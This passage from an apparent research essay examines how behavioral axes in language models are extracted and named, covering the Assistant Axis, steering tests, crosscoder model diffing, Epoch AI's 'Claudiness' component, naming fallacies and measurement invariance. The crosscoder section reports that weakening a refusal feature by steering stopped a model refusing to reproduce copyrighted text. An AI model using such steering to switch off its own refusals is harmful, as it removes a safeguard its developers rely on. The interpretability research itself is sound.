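The method yields a vector for almost any trait that a model will act out. (GPT-OSS-20B refused to write examples of "evil", so the usual procedure gave no vector for that trait.) But a vector for sarcasm doesn't show that sarcasm is one of the main ways the model's behavior varies. To find those, researchers have to collect many vectors and reduce them to a few dimensions.

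### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, did this for the characters that a model can play. They worked with Claude Sonnet 4 to list 275 roles, including gamer, oracle and hive, and Claude wrote five prompts for each. Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 240 questions under every prompt, such as "How do you view people who take credit for others' work?", which gave 1,200 responses per role from each model. For each role, they averaged the middle-layer activations over all the tokens of the responses that expressed it. They then ran PCA on these averages, separately for each model.

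Four components accounted for 70 percent of the variance between roles in Gemma, eight in Qwen and 19 in Llama. These numbers are small for spaces with thousands of dimensions, but averaging over many responses had already removed most of the variation due to questions and wording.

Lu and colleagues named each component by looking at the roles closest to its two ends. To compare models, they correlated the roles' positions on one model's component with the same roles' positions on another model's component. The question marks in the table are theirs.

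| Component | Gemma | Qwen | Llama | Correlation between models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Role-playing to Assistant-like | Role-playing to Assistant-like | Role-playing to Assistant-like | Above 0.92 for every pair |
| Second | Informal to systematic | Collective to individual | Collective to individual | 0.89 for Qwen and Llama, below 0.61 with Gemma |
| Third | Solitary to relational? | Empathetic to blunt? | Passionate to robotic? | 0.56 for Qwen and Llama, near 0 with Gemma |

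The first component runs from characters such as bard, ghost and trickster to roles such as evaluator, analyst and consultant. It is impressive that the models agree on this component, since different companies trained them. They may differ less on the other components than the results suggest, because Lu and colleagues matched components by rank without first rotating one model's components to align with another's.

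The role list helped determine the axes. The "collective" end of the second component consists of roles such as swarm, hive and egregore (a kind of group mind). That end could not have appeared if Claude had not proposed any group minds.

### How much the design favors the first component

A good way to check the first component's name is to see where the model falls when it plays no role. These default activations were not part of the PCA. On the first component, they lay 3 percent of the way from the most Assistant-like role to the least Assistant-like one. On each of the next nine components, they were at least 27 percent of the way in from either end.

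However, Lu and colleagues may have strengthened this component by how they sorted the responses. An LLM judge separated responses in which the model fully became the character from those in which it took on some of the role but still identified as an AI. For each role, each kind of response got its own average if there were at least ten. The PCA therefore had 377 to 463 rows, depending on the model, instead of one for each of the 275 roles. At least 102 roles in Llama and 188 in Qwen appeared twice. The two versions of a role differ mainly in whether the model still presents itself as an AI, which is the contrast that the first component seems to capture. Repeating the PCA with only the fully adopted roles would show how much this duplication matters.

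A second analysis used 240 traits instead of roles and had no such pairs. Each row was a trait's persona vector, and four to seven components accounted for 70 percent of the variance. The first component ran from traits such as conscientious, methodical and calm to traits such as flippant, mercurial and bitter, and its correlations between models were above 0.81. The second and third components also matched fairly well between models, with correlations of 0.70 or more. Lu and colleagues take this as further evidence that likeness to the Assistant is the main axis.

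The axis could also measure approval, like Peabody and Goldberg's general evaluation factor. Developers train assistants to have traits that people approve of, so the two readings predict nearly the same order of traits. The leading axes also depend on the trait list and the model, since Geng and colleagues found competence and warmth instead.

In a fourth model, Llama 3.1 70B, the first component of the role analysis did not clearly separate Assistant-like roles from the rest, and the model's default activations were not at either end of it. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend computing the direction, which they call the Assistant Axis, by subtracting the average of the fully adopted roles from the default activations. At the middle layer of the three main models, the cosine between this contrast and the first component is above 0.71, so the two are related but not interchangeable. A bottom-up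 analysis suggested the Assistant Axis, but most of the experiments use the contrast, which is top-down.

### Whether the axes exist before assistant training

Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis on the pretrained version of Gemma 2 27B, which has not been trained as an assistant, by giving it responses the assistant version had written. The first three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with the originals. They take this as a sign that the axes come from pretraining.

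However, both versions processed the same text, in which a ghost's replies look very different from an analyst's. The result shows that the pretrained model represents those differences in much the same way as the other version, but it doesn't show that the pretrained model's own writing varies along the same axes.

Steering gives better evidence on this point. Lu and colleagues took the Assistant Axis from the assistant-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, added it to the pretrained versions, and had those models complete openings such as "My job is to". Steering toward the Assistant end produced more helping and professional roles, such as therapist and consultant, and fewer religious ones.

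### Why steering is a stronger test than inspection

When a researcher names a component after its most extreme roles, they are choosing a word to fit data they have already seen, and some word will nearly always fit. Steering the model along that direction tests whether the name predicts new behavior, and whether the direction affects behavior or is only correlated with it.

If the axis measures closeness to the default Assistant, steering a model away from that end should make it more likely to take on a role fully. Lu and colleagues tested this with 50 roles close to the Assistant end, such as lawyer and debugger, because models usually still call themselves AI when playing them. They used four prompts for each role and asked the model questions such as "Who are you?" while steering it.

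The prediction held in all three models. For example, when asked where it came from while playing an economist, the unsteered Qwen named the Alibaba laboratory that developed it, while the steered Qwen said it was born in São Paulo. Steering along the first principal component instead of the contrast had similar effects, so the result also supports the name given to that component.

When steered, Qwen mostly took on human identities and Gemma nonhuman ones, while Llama took on both about equally. Under stronger steering, Llama and Gemma began to write in a mystical, theatrical style. The steering test supports the name of the Assistant end, but the other end may have no single meaning beyond "not the Assistant". Lu and colleagues did not run steering tests on the other components, which they named by inspection alone.

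Beckmann and Butlin steered more selectively. They took a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had started describing itself as conscious, and moved only the stored activations from its earlier replies along the Assistant Axis. They then asked the model ten times who it was. It always called itself a "ghost in the machine" without the edit and a "language model" with it.

In another experiment on the same conversation, they kept the model near the Assistant end of the axis while it wrote its replies. Its position while it read the user's messages hardly changed. Beckmann and Butlin suggest that the model uses the same direction to represent the user when reading. The evidence comes from only one conversation, but if they are right, "Assistant-like" correctly describes the direction only for the tokens the model writes.

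### What steering leaves untested

A successful steering test doesn't show that the direction is the only one with that effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, explain why. For a small push of strength α along v, the change in the model's output scores is approximately

αJv

where J is a table of how strongly each output score responds to each activation. If some other direction w has no effect on the output, so that Jw = 0, then v + w steers exactly as v does. The output can't tell us which of the two the model uses to represent the trait.

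The argument has a gap because J changes with the prompt. A direction that has no effect on one prompt may have an effect on another, and the proof doesn't show that any direction has no effect on every prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath also tested five traits in two small models. Adding a random perpendicular direction to a steering vector barely changed the trait scores, but the sum still contained the whole original vector. Vectors from two different extraction methods also produced similar scores, although the cosines between them ranged from −0.54 to 0.32. Vectors that point in partly opposite directions would normally push a trait in opposite ways, so the similar scores may mean that neither vector had much effect.

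Better evidence comes from cases where a very different direction clearly steers the same behavior. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) reports that vectors for roles such as skeptic steer sycophancy about as well as a vector built for that purpose, although their cosines with it are below 0.17 in absolute value. Nearly perpendicular axes also shifted choices in Liu and colleagues' controls. So a researcher who reduces sycophancy by steering along a direction can't conclude that it is "the sycophancy direction". The model may have become more skeptical in general, which would also affect answers where no user is seeking agreement.

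Strong steering can also push activations well outside their normal range, which may explain the mystical style in Llama and Gemma. It is useful to check as well whether an unsteered model's movements along the axis correlate with the expected changes in behavior.

### Whether the Assistant is a single direction

Lu and colleagues extracted their axis in English. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) repeated the extraction with Qwen3-32B in 31 languages, using 30 of the roles and 50 of the questions. The axes from two separate English runs had a cosine similarity of 0.969. Cosine similarity between the English axis and the other languages' axes averaged 0.743 and ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili.

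Noise explains little of the Swahili result. Two Swahili runs agreed at 0.886, and correcting for noise by dividing 0.378 by √(0.969 × 0.886) raises it only to 0.41. Languages with a larger share of web text generally had axes closer to the English one, with a rank correlation of 0.774. Chinese was an exception, with a similarity to the English axis of only 0.62.

Something other than a different Assistant could still explain the result. GPT-5.6 Sol translated the prompts, and no human checked the translations. The model also fully adopted its role in 82 percent of responses in the languages with the most web text, but only 38 percent in those with the least. Yoo and colleagues computed the axis using only responses in which the model fully adopted its role, and they found the same trend when they included all responses. Whatever the explanation, a researcher who projects Swahili conversations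 onto the English axis can't assume that the scores mean the same thing as they do in English.

The name also obscures the difference between two ways of leaving the Assistant, playing an assigned persona and writing a character in a story. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to compare three kinds of speaker in Gemma-3-4B: the default Assistant, four assigned personas (including an English teacher and a dog) and characters in stories that the model wrote. Many of the features active for the Assistant were also active for the personas, but few were active for the story characters. At the middle and late layers, features that could bring out Assistant-like behavior remained active in role-play but not in stories.

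Role-play and stories shared features for immersed, vivid writing, which Danilov and colleagues connect with movement along the Assistant Axis. If that is right, a low score on the axis could mean that the model is writing immersively while much of the Assistant remains. But the evidence that stories lack the Assistant core is limited, because only five such features passed their filters at the middle layer and two at the late one.

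### What persona space can say about models

Each of these analyses compares personas or traits within one model, so the axes, like those of Geng and colleagues, don't show how models differ. Beckmann and Butlin noted in April 2026 that the evidence for a low-dimensional persona space came from a single study with 275 roles.

Persona space also captures only part of the variation in a model's activations during ordinary use. Lu and colleagues projected 18,777 Assistant responses from real chats onto its components, which accounted for 19 to 34 percent of the variance, depending on the model. They expect the rest to reflect the content and syntax of the responses. Some of the variance within persona space may not concern persona either. For example, a request for a poem will probably also move activations along a direction that separates poets from analysts.

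A model's position on the Assistant Axis varies with the conversation. Lu and colleagues had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed near the Assistant end when helping with code, but moved away from it in conversations about emotional problems or the nature of AI. The meaning of the user's latest message predicted 53 to 77 percent of the variance in the next reply's position. A fair comparison of models would therefore need to use the same conversations for each model.

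Persona space could still help to compare models. Lu and colleagues found that the traits closest to the model's default state were calm and methodical for Gemma, pensive and educational for Qwen, and strategic and diplomatic for Llama. With enough models, a researcher could build a table with a row for each model and a column for its default position on each of the 240 traits, then look for the axes that separate the rows. This would show how the models differ, provided that a score on a trait such as "calm" means the same thing in each.

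### Features that belong to one model

Crosscoders compare the activations of two models without a list of traits or roles. They extend the sparse autoencoder by learning one set of features for both models. Researchers had previously used them only to compare a model with a further-trained version of itself. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) applied them to models with different architectures.

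Both models process the same text, and the crosscoder has to reconstruct each one's activations from a small number of active features. In an ordinary crosscoder, any feature can contribute to both reconstructions. Training then favors shared features, because a feature that helps with both models reduces the error more than one that helps with only one. Jiralerspong and Bricken instead divided the features into three groups, for model A only, for model B only, and for both. Apart from a small term that keeps features from falling out of use, training minimizes

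Σ ( |x_A − x̂_A|² + |x_B − x̂_B|² )

Here x_A and x_B are the two models' activations, and x̂_A and x̂_B are their reconstructions. Each reconstruction can use only the shared features and that model's own features. In artificial data with known differences, this version found more of the features that belonged to only one model, but it usually produced more false positives.

The researchers set the sizes of the groups in advance, reserving 5 percent of the 131,072 features, or about 6,550, for each model. The crosscoder will fill those places no matter how similar the models are, so the number of exclusive features does not measure how much the models differ.

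The table shows the main differences that Jiralerspong and Bricken report.

| Comparison | Model | Exclusive features |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B | Llama | American exceptionalism |
| | Qwen | Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party; separate features for Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending abroad |
| GPT-OSS-20B and a DeepSeek version of Qwen3-8B | GPT-OSS | Identity as ChatGPT; refusal on copyright grounds |
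| | DeepSeek | Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party |

They checked these features by steering the models with them. Strengthening the Party feature made Qwen produce propaganda about subjects it normally refuses to discuss, such as Tiananmen Square, while weakening it led to a more truthful reply. Strengthening the copyright feature made GPT-OSS refuse even to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. When they weakened it, the model stopped refusing to reproduce copyrighted texts, but mostly made up their contents.

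To test exclusivity, Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a separate linear map from one model's activations to the other's. They used it to translate each feature, steered both models, and had Claude Opus 4.1 judge how similar the effects were. All the main features got the highest exclusivity score, which means the effects were completely different. But a feature would also get that score if the map translated it badly, so a low score is stronger evidence than a high one. The score also reflects only how a model represents something, so Llama may be able to state the Party's positions accurately without having a matching direction for them.

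Only some of the findings were stable. Across five training runs with different random starts or group sizes, the broad Party feature appeared every time, the American exceptionalism feature four times, and the narrower Chinese political features two or three times.

Jiralerspong and Bricken acknowledge that most of the exclusive features do not correspond to meaningful differences in behavior. They advise using the method as a first screening and verifying anything it finds with steering and outside tests. Human expectations also influence this stage, because Claude labeled the features and the researchers then picked out labels that sounded concerning. Earlier work had led them to expect the political features. They did not know about the copyright difference beforehand, so that feature is the best evidence that the method can find something new.

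A more basic limit for finding behavioral dimensions is that the crosscoder gives each shared feature a single activation, calculated from both models together. Suppose both models represent warmth, but one writes much more warmly than the other. Warmth would probably be a shared feature, and because both models read the same text, the crosscoder would not record this difference. It is suited to finding features that only one model represents, but most of the axes in the earlier studies describe differences of degree.

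## How axes get their names and how a name can be tested

Someone has to name each axis, whatever evidence it comes from, and two people can give the same axis different names. This happened in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The group collected scores on benchmarks created since 2023, kept the models with at least eight scores, estimated the missing scores from similar cases and ran PCA on the resulting table.

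The first component explained about half the variance. Its largest weights were all positive, so models that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on others. Epoch AI called this component general capability. In a parallel analysis, the second component was borderline and the rest looked like noise. The table lists the benchmarks with the largest weights on the second component.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
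|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work in a simulated software company | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a computer desktop | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer desktop | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Predicting motion from pictures | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Understanding video | −0.35 |

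The post's author first read this axis as something like being good at agentic tasks but bad at vision, and perhaps at math. A colleague said, "it's Claude". The five highest-scoring models were all Claude models, from the two 2024 versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4. The five lowest were all from OpenAI: GPT-5, GPT-4o-mini, two versions of GPT-4o, and o4-mini.

Both names fit the same PCA results. PCA gives every benchmark a weight and every model a score. The author's name for the axis describes the weights, and the colleague's describes the scores. "Anthropic versus OpenAI" would fit the ten extreme models just as well.

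The two names lead to different predictions about a new model. Suppose OpenAI releases a model that is unusually good at operating a computer but relatively weak at math and video. The author's name for the axis would place it at the high end, and the colleague's name would place it at the low end. Its score would be high, because the score is a weighted sum of benchmark results. But only the colleague's name helps us guess how the next Claude model will do before anyone has tested it.

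We can partly check the author's name for the axis against the benchmarks missing from the table. The seven listed make up just over 80 percent of the total squared weight, and no other benchmark has a weight larger than 0.26 in either direction. The others include SWE-bench Verified, in which agents repair real software, and two more math benchmarks. Someone who knew only the name would have expected all three to have large weights. The name also fits OSWorld and OSUniverse badly, since models usually have to read screenshots to operate a desktop.

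The name affects what Epoch AI concludes. Epoch AI links the axis to Anthropic's focus on agentic coding and takes this as evidence, which it admits is not very strong, that developers must work on each ability separately. The evidence is weaker still because the axis gives little weight to SWE-bench Verified, which measures agentic coding more directly than most benchmarks.

### How a name adds content

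Researchers usually name an axis after its most extreme items, which may not represent the rest. Anthropic labels four values at each end of its axes, but roughly 60 to 90 of the 339 values contribute more than average to each axis. In Contreras's questionnaire, a high scorer on Boldness is supposed to be original, confident and opinionated. Yet the fifth-strongest of the ten Boldness items is about adding reminders that individual situations differ, even when answering simple factual questions, which doesn't suggest confidence.

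Ease of naming can also decide which axes a study reports. In the four-feature example, "caution" and "warmth" fit no better than the turned axes, but they are easier to name. Contreras rejected a six-factor solution partly because only two of the seven items on the additional factor clearly supported its provisional label, "Expansiveness/Openness". That was reasonable, but once a researcher has dropped the factors that are hard to name, clear names are no longer evidence for those that remain. Extra factors can also get convincing names. *Risky Business*, a study of survey data, warns that items measuring a single thing often produce several factors, which researchers then interpret as separate concepts.

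An axis name can imply approval or disapproval that isn't in the data, as "Responsible" did for agents that write "we" and "please". For the Deference end of Anthropic's axis, "flexibility" would fit the values just as well and sound like praise, while "obedience" would sound like a fault. The name alone could sway a developer deciding whether to train a model toward that end of the axis.

Many studies have a language model name each axis, as Biedma and colleagues did with GPT-4. Because its training data includes a great deal about human personality, a language model given "we", "please" and "thanks" together will probably suggest agreeableness, whether or not the AI models that use those words behave agreeably in other ways. *What are we really measuring?* argues that even in human questionnaires, factors can arise from similar wording instead of shared psychology. A language model would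 be very good at naming such a factor, because it recognizes similar wording easily.

### The naming fallacy and reification

The naming fallacy is the belief that an axis must measure what it is named after. *Latent Variables*, a guide to these methods, gives an example from data on small geographic areas. The first component of the data looks like socioeconomic status, but it may only reflect population size, because areas that score high on it have high values on every variable.

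Reification is the further step of treating the axis as a real thing that causes the behavior. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* traces the habit to Charles Spearman's work on intelligence. Psychologists find that test scores correlate positively and conclude that some underlying attribute produces them. Revelle (2024), in *The seductive beauty of latent variable models*, calls factors "convenient fictions", one of several ways to organize a table of correlations.

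Epoch AI avoids this mistake with its first component. General capability might be one ability that improves performance on everything, or it might be many separate abilities that developers improve at once because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either case.

A factor model that fits well doesn't show that a factor's name is right. In *A valid and reliable measure of nothing*, people answered questionnaire items that had no meaning, and a common-factor model still fit their answers very well. The researchers rejected the model only after comparing it with one that sorted respondents into categories.

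*A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation* takes a more direct approach, using variables from outside the questionnaire. Suppose a single factor η really does cause the answers to every item, so that

xᵢ = λᵢη + eᵢ

where λᵢ is the item's loading and eᵢ is everything specific to that item. If an outside variable z is related to the items only through the factor, then

cov(xᵢ, z) = λᵢ cov(η, z)

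and dividing each item's covariance with z by its loading should give the same number for every item. For example, Contreras's Verbosity factor has items about disclaimers and items about extra background. If newer models claimed fewer disclaimers but more background, the two kinds of item would give numbers with opposite signs, and a single cause could not explain both. The test can't prove that a factor is real, because several causes may happen to produce the same pattern. With 25 models, it would also detect only large departures.

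### One name for two things, two names for one

The jingle fallacy is assuming that two measures with the same name measure the same thing, and the jangle fallacy is assuming that two measures with different names measure different things. *Detecting jingle and jangle fallacies by identifying consistencies and variabilities* traces the term "jingle" back more than 120 years. A writer who thought "intelligence" and "achievement" were two names for one thing later coined "jangle".

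Both problems are common in psychology. *Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle* illustrates jingle with two "orderliness" measures, one with the item "I do unexpected things" and the other with "I can never find anything", and jangle with "grit" and "conscientiousness". According to *Psychological measures aren’t toothbrushes*, one database of tests contains 15 different measures called "job satisfaction scale".

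Studies of AI models already have a likely jingle in "deference", and a possible jangle in "guardedness" and "caution".

| Name | Study | What a high score reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | Contreras | Weaker agreement with 26 statements, mostly about good practice |
| Deference | Anthropic | Accommodation, adaptability, respect for preferences, engagement |
| Guardedness | Contreras | Agreement with 16 statements about declining doubtful requests, staying impersonal and other habits |
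| Caution | Anthropic | Responsible communication, responsibility, responsible guidance, harm reduction |

A model scores high on Contreras's Deference by disagreeing with all 26 of its statements. Only about five concern standing up to the user, such as re-examining the evidence when a user challenges an answer. Others concern matching reply length to the question, organizing long answers with headings, or using words like "let's". The statement "I defer to the user's chosen approach" belongs to a different factor, Responsiveness, and agreeing with it lowers that score.

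Every model averaged below 2 on the five-point Deference scale, so all of them mostly agreed with the 26 statements. Contreras takes this to mean that every model rejects a deferential description of itself. But most of the statements describe things developers want from an assistant, so the factor could equally be called "reluctance to claim good qualities".

Anthropic's Deference is closer in content to Contreras's description of Responsiveness, whose high scorers adapt and engage. The two studies may therefore have used "Deference" for different things and given similar things different names.

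The case of guardedness and caution is less clear. Six of the 16 Guardedness statements are about refusing requests or treating them as risky, while several others are about keeping a distance, such as being functional rather than personable. In English, "guarded" can mean either careful or reserved, so the name fits both groups and doesn't distinguish them. One statement describes spending more time on likely outcomes than on rare dangers, which is strange for a cautious model.

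At the Caution end of Anthropic's axis, Opus 4.7 often warns users about risks they didn't ask about. Contreras puts unrequested disclaimers and safety warnings under Verbosity. A model that answers every question in full and adds a warning could therefore score high on Caution and Verbosity but low on Guardedness.

In Contreras's data, the models' Deference and Guardedness scores correlate at −0.64. This seems to support treating deference and caution as opposites, as Anthropic does, but the correlation could partly reflect a general habit of agreeing with statements. A model gets a high Deference score by disagreeing with statements and a high Guardedness score by agreeing with them, so the habit would lower Deference and raise Guardedness. It would also lower Responsiveness, whose statements are all ones that a high scorer rejects, and raise Boldness, whose statements are all ones that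 a high scorer accepts.

A habit of agreeing is also consistent with the other two large correlations between factor scores, which are −0.63 between Responsiveness and Boldness and 0.43 between Responsiveness and Deference. High scorers on Responsiveness also reject both "I follow a user's instructions exactly as stated" and "I treat user instructions as a starting point rather than a fixed specification", which are nearly opposites. The habit can't explain everything, because it should also produce a clear positive correlation between Guardedness and Boldness, but that correlation is weak. Contreras acknowledges that such a habit may inflate the scales' consistency, but describes only Boldness and Verbosity as scales that run in one direction.

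### When the name becomes the measurement

The names also affected how Contreras tested the questionnaire. People and LLM judges rated replies on one statement per factor, not on the questionnaire's items. The statement for Deference was "The AI deferred to the user rather than offering its own judgment". The correlation of −0.10 between self-reports and human ratings might mean that models describe themselves badly, or that this statement doesn't describe what the 26 items measure.

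The LLM judges had trouble with the statement too. Their ratings of Deference correlated only 0.32 with one another on average, compared with 0.83 for Guardedness.

Verbosity is the factor whose rating statement most closely matches its items. People rated whether a reply gave more information than the user asked for, and one of the strongest items is about providing more background than the user asked for. Verbosity is also the only factor on which self-reports and human ratings showed some agreement. For Deference, the study tested the factor's name as much as the models' self-reports. This doesn't overturn Contreras's main conclusion, since self-reports also failed to predict simple counts such as words per reply.

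### Checking two names against each other

*Semantic embeddings reveal and address taxonomic incommensurability in psychological measurement* describes a quick way to look for both fallacies. A program turns each scale's name and items into embeddings, then measures how similar they are to those of other scales. Similar names with dissimilar items suggest a jingle, and dissimilar names with similar items suggest a jangle. The number of cases depends on the researcher's threshold for "similar", but the proportion of jingles to jangles changes little.

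The program would probably show that the two Deference measures have quite different content despite their identical names. But it compares only the measures' text, and measures with similar text can still rank models differently, as Contreras's statements and scenarios did.

The better test is to score the same models on both measures. In *Extending Lawson and Robins' (2021) guideline*, Blötner (2025) recommends predicting how each measure should correlate with outside criteria, then testing whether the correlations differ as expected. For Guardedness and Caution, the criteria could be the share of harmless requests a model refuses and the number of warnings it adds. If Guardedness and Caution correlated equally with each criterion, there would be little reason to keep both names.

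This needs many more models than Contreras's 25. At present, the two studies have only Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 in common.

*Beyond redundancy* points out that psychologists have paid more attention to jangle (different names for the same thing) than to jingle (the same name for different things), because standard methods can detect when two measures overlap. To find a jingle, someone must first suspect that two scales with the same name measure different things, and the shared name gives them little reason to check.

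### Finding the item that doesn't belong

Intrusion tests come from research on topic models, which group words that tend to occur in the same documents. Jonathan Chang and colleagues introduced them in 2009 in *Reading Tea Leaves*. In one test, people see five words typical of a topic and a sixth that is unlikely in that topic but common in another. If the topic makes sense, people should spot the intruder far more often than the one time in six expected from guessing. Chang and colleagues also found that models that were better at predicting new text could have topics that made less sense to people.

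For a behavioral axis, the typical words would be the items with the largest loadings at one end, and the intruder would come from another axis. The test can detect an axis whose items have nothing obvious in common, but it can't detect a wrong name, because the people taking it don't see the name. It is also too easy when the items are near-synonyms. Most people would pick "efficiency" out of a list with "warmth", "positivity", "positive framing" and "encouragement", but that wouldn't show whether models differ in warmth.

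A small change would make the intruder task a test of the axis's name. The researcher could tell people that five of the six statements belong to an axis called "deference", and use "I defer to the user's chosen approach" as the intruder. Anyone who trusted the name would keep that statement and remove one that belongs. If people picked out the intruder more often without the name than with it, the name would be misleading.

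### Scoring a name by what it predicts

Researchers who study sparse autoencoders have a more direct method. Once a language model has written an explanation of a feature, such as "mentions of sailing", another model uses the explanation to predict where the feature will be active. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, describe three versions:

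- In simulation, the model predicts how active the feature is at each token, and the score is the correlation with the real activations.
- In detection, it picks out the texts that activate the feature.
- In fuzzing, it sees texts with some tokens marked and judges whether the marks are in the right places.

Heap and colleagues then asked whether a high score means the feature reflects something the network has learned. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. In the largest model, explanations of features from the random copy scored about as well as those from the trained network. The gap was wider in the smaller models.

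Features in the random networks tended to respond to only one or a few tokens, while features in the trained networks became less tied to single tokens in later layers. An explanation such as "the word *dog*" can accurately describe a feature in a network that has learned nothing. A high score is therefore evidence that the explanation is accurate, but not that the feature is important.

The same procedure works for the name of an axis. One person names the axis from half of its features. Another, who sees only the name, predicts the loadings of the other half, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual loadings. Near-synonyms must go in the same half, or the prediction will be too easy. The test exposes names that fit only the extreme items, as the missing benchmarks did in Epoch AI's analysis. It can't show what causes the pattern or distinguish between two names that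 predict the same loadings.

### Blind naming and decoys

In blind naming, several people and language models name an axis without seeing the name the researcher chose or one another's answers. Other people then try to match the names to the right axes. With five axes, guessing would match one name in five on average. This method catches names that only one researcher would have chosen, but not assumptions that everybody shares. Language models are likely to share many assumptions because they were trained on much the same text, so their agreement should count for less than agreement between people.

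The name people give an axis also depends on what they are shown. People who saw only Epoch AI's benchmark weights might all have written "computer use", while people who saw only the list of models might all have written "Claude". Each group would agree despite having only half the information. One group should therefore name the axis from the features and another from the models.

I know a name fits too easily when it would fit noise as well, and decoy axes test for this.

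To make decoy axes, the researcher shuffles each column of the table separately, so that every feature keeps its values but loses its relation to the others, and then extracts and rotates axes as before. Namers receive the real and decoy axes mixed together and rate how well each name fits. If the decoys get equally convincing names, a convincing name is no evidence that an axis is real.

Shuffled data may be too easy to recognize. In a comparable control, Heap and colleagues replaced the trained network's input with random noise, and the explanations scored near chance. Their random networks were much harder to tell from the trained one because they still processed real text. A harder decoy for a behavioral axis would group items by similarity of meaning, without using any data from models. If namers can't tell that axis from the real one, the name may reflect only the wording of the items.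 Neither kind of decoy can show that a real axis has the wrong name.

### Registering a name in advance

A researcher can also publish a name and its predictions before scoring any new models. For Epoch AI's second component, the researcher would predict where the next models from several developers will score, first using the name "Claude" and then using "good at agentic tasks, but bad at vision and math". The most useful models are those for which the two predictions differ. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released models since the analysis, and a researcher could still use those models by fixing the predictions before looking at their scores.

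This test catches names that fit only because someone chose them after seeing the results, but it misses names that predict well for the wrong reason. If every new Claude model is good at operating computers, both names will keep predicting well. Steering can help distinguish such explanations, but only for directions inside a model.

Contreras came close to such a test by turning the factor names into rating statements before people rated any replies. The models were the same ones that had produced the factors, but the ratings were new evidence.

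### Whether a name has to be neutral

One could object that this standard is too strict for a name. No description is neutral, since even a list of loadings depends on how someone worded the items. People also choose names in order to use them. If "Claudiness" helps a company guess which model will operate a desktop best, it may not matter whether the axis is really about Claude.

Revelle defends a similar view of psychological tests. In the 1950s, psychologists began to judge a test by whether it measured a theoretical construct rather than by how well it predicted some outcome. Jane Loevinger compared tests built only for prediction to rules for boiling an egg, which add nothing to chemistry. Revelle replies that boiling an egg is sometimes more useful than years of studying chemistry.

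Some data support this view. Revelle reports that the nine items of an impulsivity scale correlated only 0.11 with one another on average, while people's answers to the same item several weeks apart correlated 0.52. Much of what each item reliably measures is therefore specific to that item, and a name for what the items share leaves that out. Someone who only wants to predict an outcome may do better using the items separately, without naming what they share.

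But if a name only has to predict, the choice between two names still matters when they predict different things. A company that reads the second component as "Claude" might ignore an OpenAI model that is excellent at operating computers. A company that uses "Guardedness" to find a model that refuses risky requests might get a model that is merely impersonal. Researchers can't avoid interpretation, but they can report the main alternatives to each name and what evidence would decide between them.

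| Axis | Published name | Alternative | What would help to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's second component | Claudiness | Computer use over video and hard math | The score of an OpenAI model that specializes in computer use |
| Contreras's factor with 26 statements | Deference | Reluctance to claim good qualities | Whether high scorers give in when a user pushes back |
| Contreras's factor with 16 statements | Guardedness | Impersonality | Whether high scorers refuse more requests or only sound more formal |
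| One end of Anthropic's first axis | Caution | Giving unrequested warnings | Whether high scorers also decline more requests |

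## When an axis can be compared across models

A score gap between two models is informative only if the scale measures the same thing in the same way in both. If one model scores 3.5 on a caution questionnaire and another scores 3.9, the higher scorer may be more cautious, or it may just agree more readily with statements. *Position* (2025), a paper that argues for tests designed specifically for AI, treats measurement invariance as a necessary condition for comparing populations. Psychologists define it with the factor model for a single item:

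x = τ + λη + e

Here x is the answer, η the trait, λ the loading, e everything else, and τ the intercept, which is the expected answer when η is zero. Invariance has three levels:

- Configural invariance means that the same items belong to the same factors in every group.
- Metric invariance adds equal loadings, so a given increase in the trait raises the answer by the same amount in every group.
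- Scalar invariance adds equal intercepts. Only then do equal traits produce equal average scores.

Suppose two companies' models warn users and decline requests equally often, so they are equally cautious. The table shows expected scores, on a scale from 1 to 5, for two models with high caution (η = 1) and two with low caution (η = −1).

| What is equal | Company A | Company B | Scores at η = 1 | Scores at η = −1 |
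|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern only | 3 + 0.5η | 3 + η | 3.5 and 4.0 | 2.5 and 2.0 |
| Pattern and loadings | 3 + 0.5η | 3.4 + 0.5η | 3.5 and 3.9 | 2.5 and 2.9 |
| Pattern, loadings and intercepts | 3 + 0.5η | 3 + 0.5η | 3.5 and 3.5 | 2.5 and 2.5 |

If the loadings are unequal, company B's model looks more cautious in one pair and less cautious in the other. If the loadings are equal but the intercepts are not, B's models always score 0.4 too high, so a researcher could still compare them with one another but not with A's.

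### Response habits and judges

A habit of agreeing with statements changes the intercepts. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave personality and risk-preference tests to 56 models and compared their answers with those of large human samples. They found that response bias accounted for 81 to 90 percent of the variance in the models' answers, compared with 9 to 16 percent in people's, according to *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark for cultural values.

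The effect on a score depends on how the scale is written. If the habit raises every answer by b, and agreement counts toward the trait on a share p of the items, the average score shifts by

(2p − 1)b

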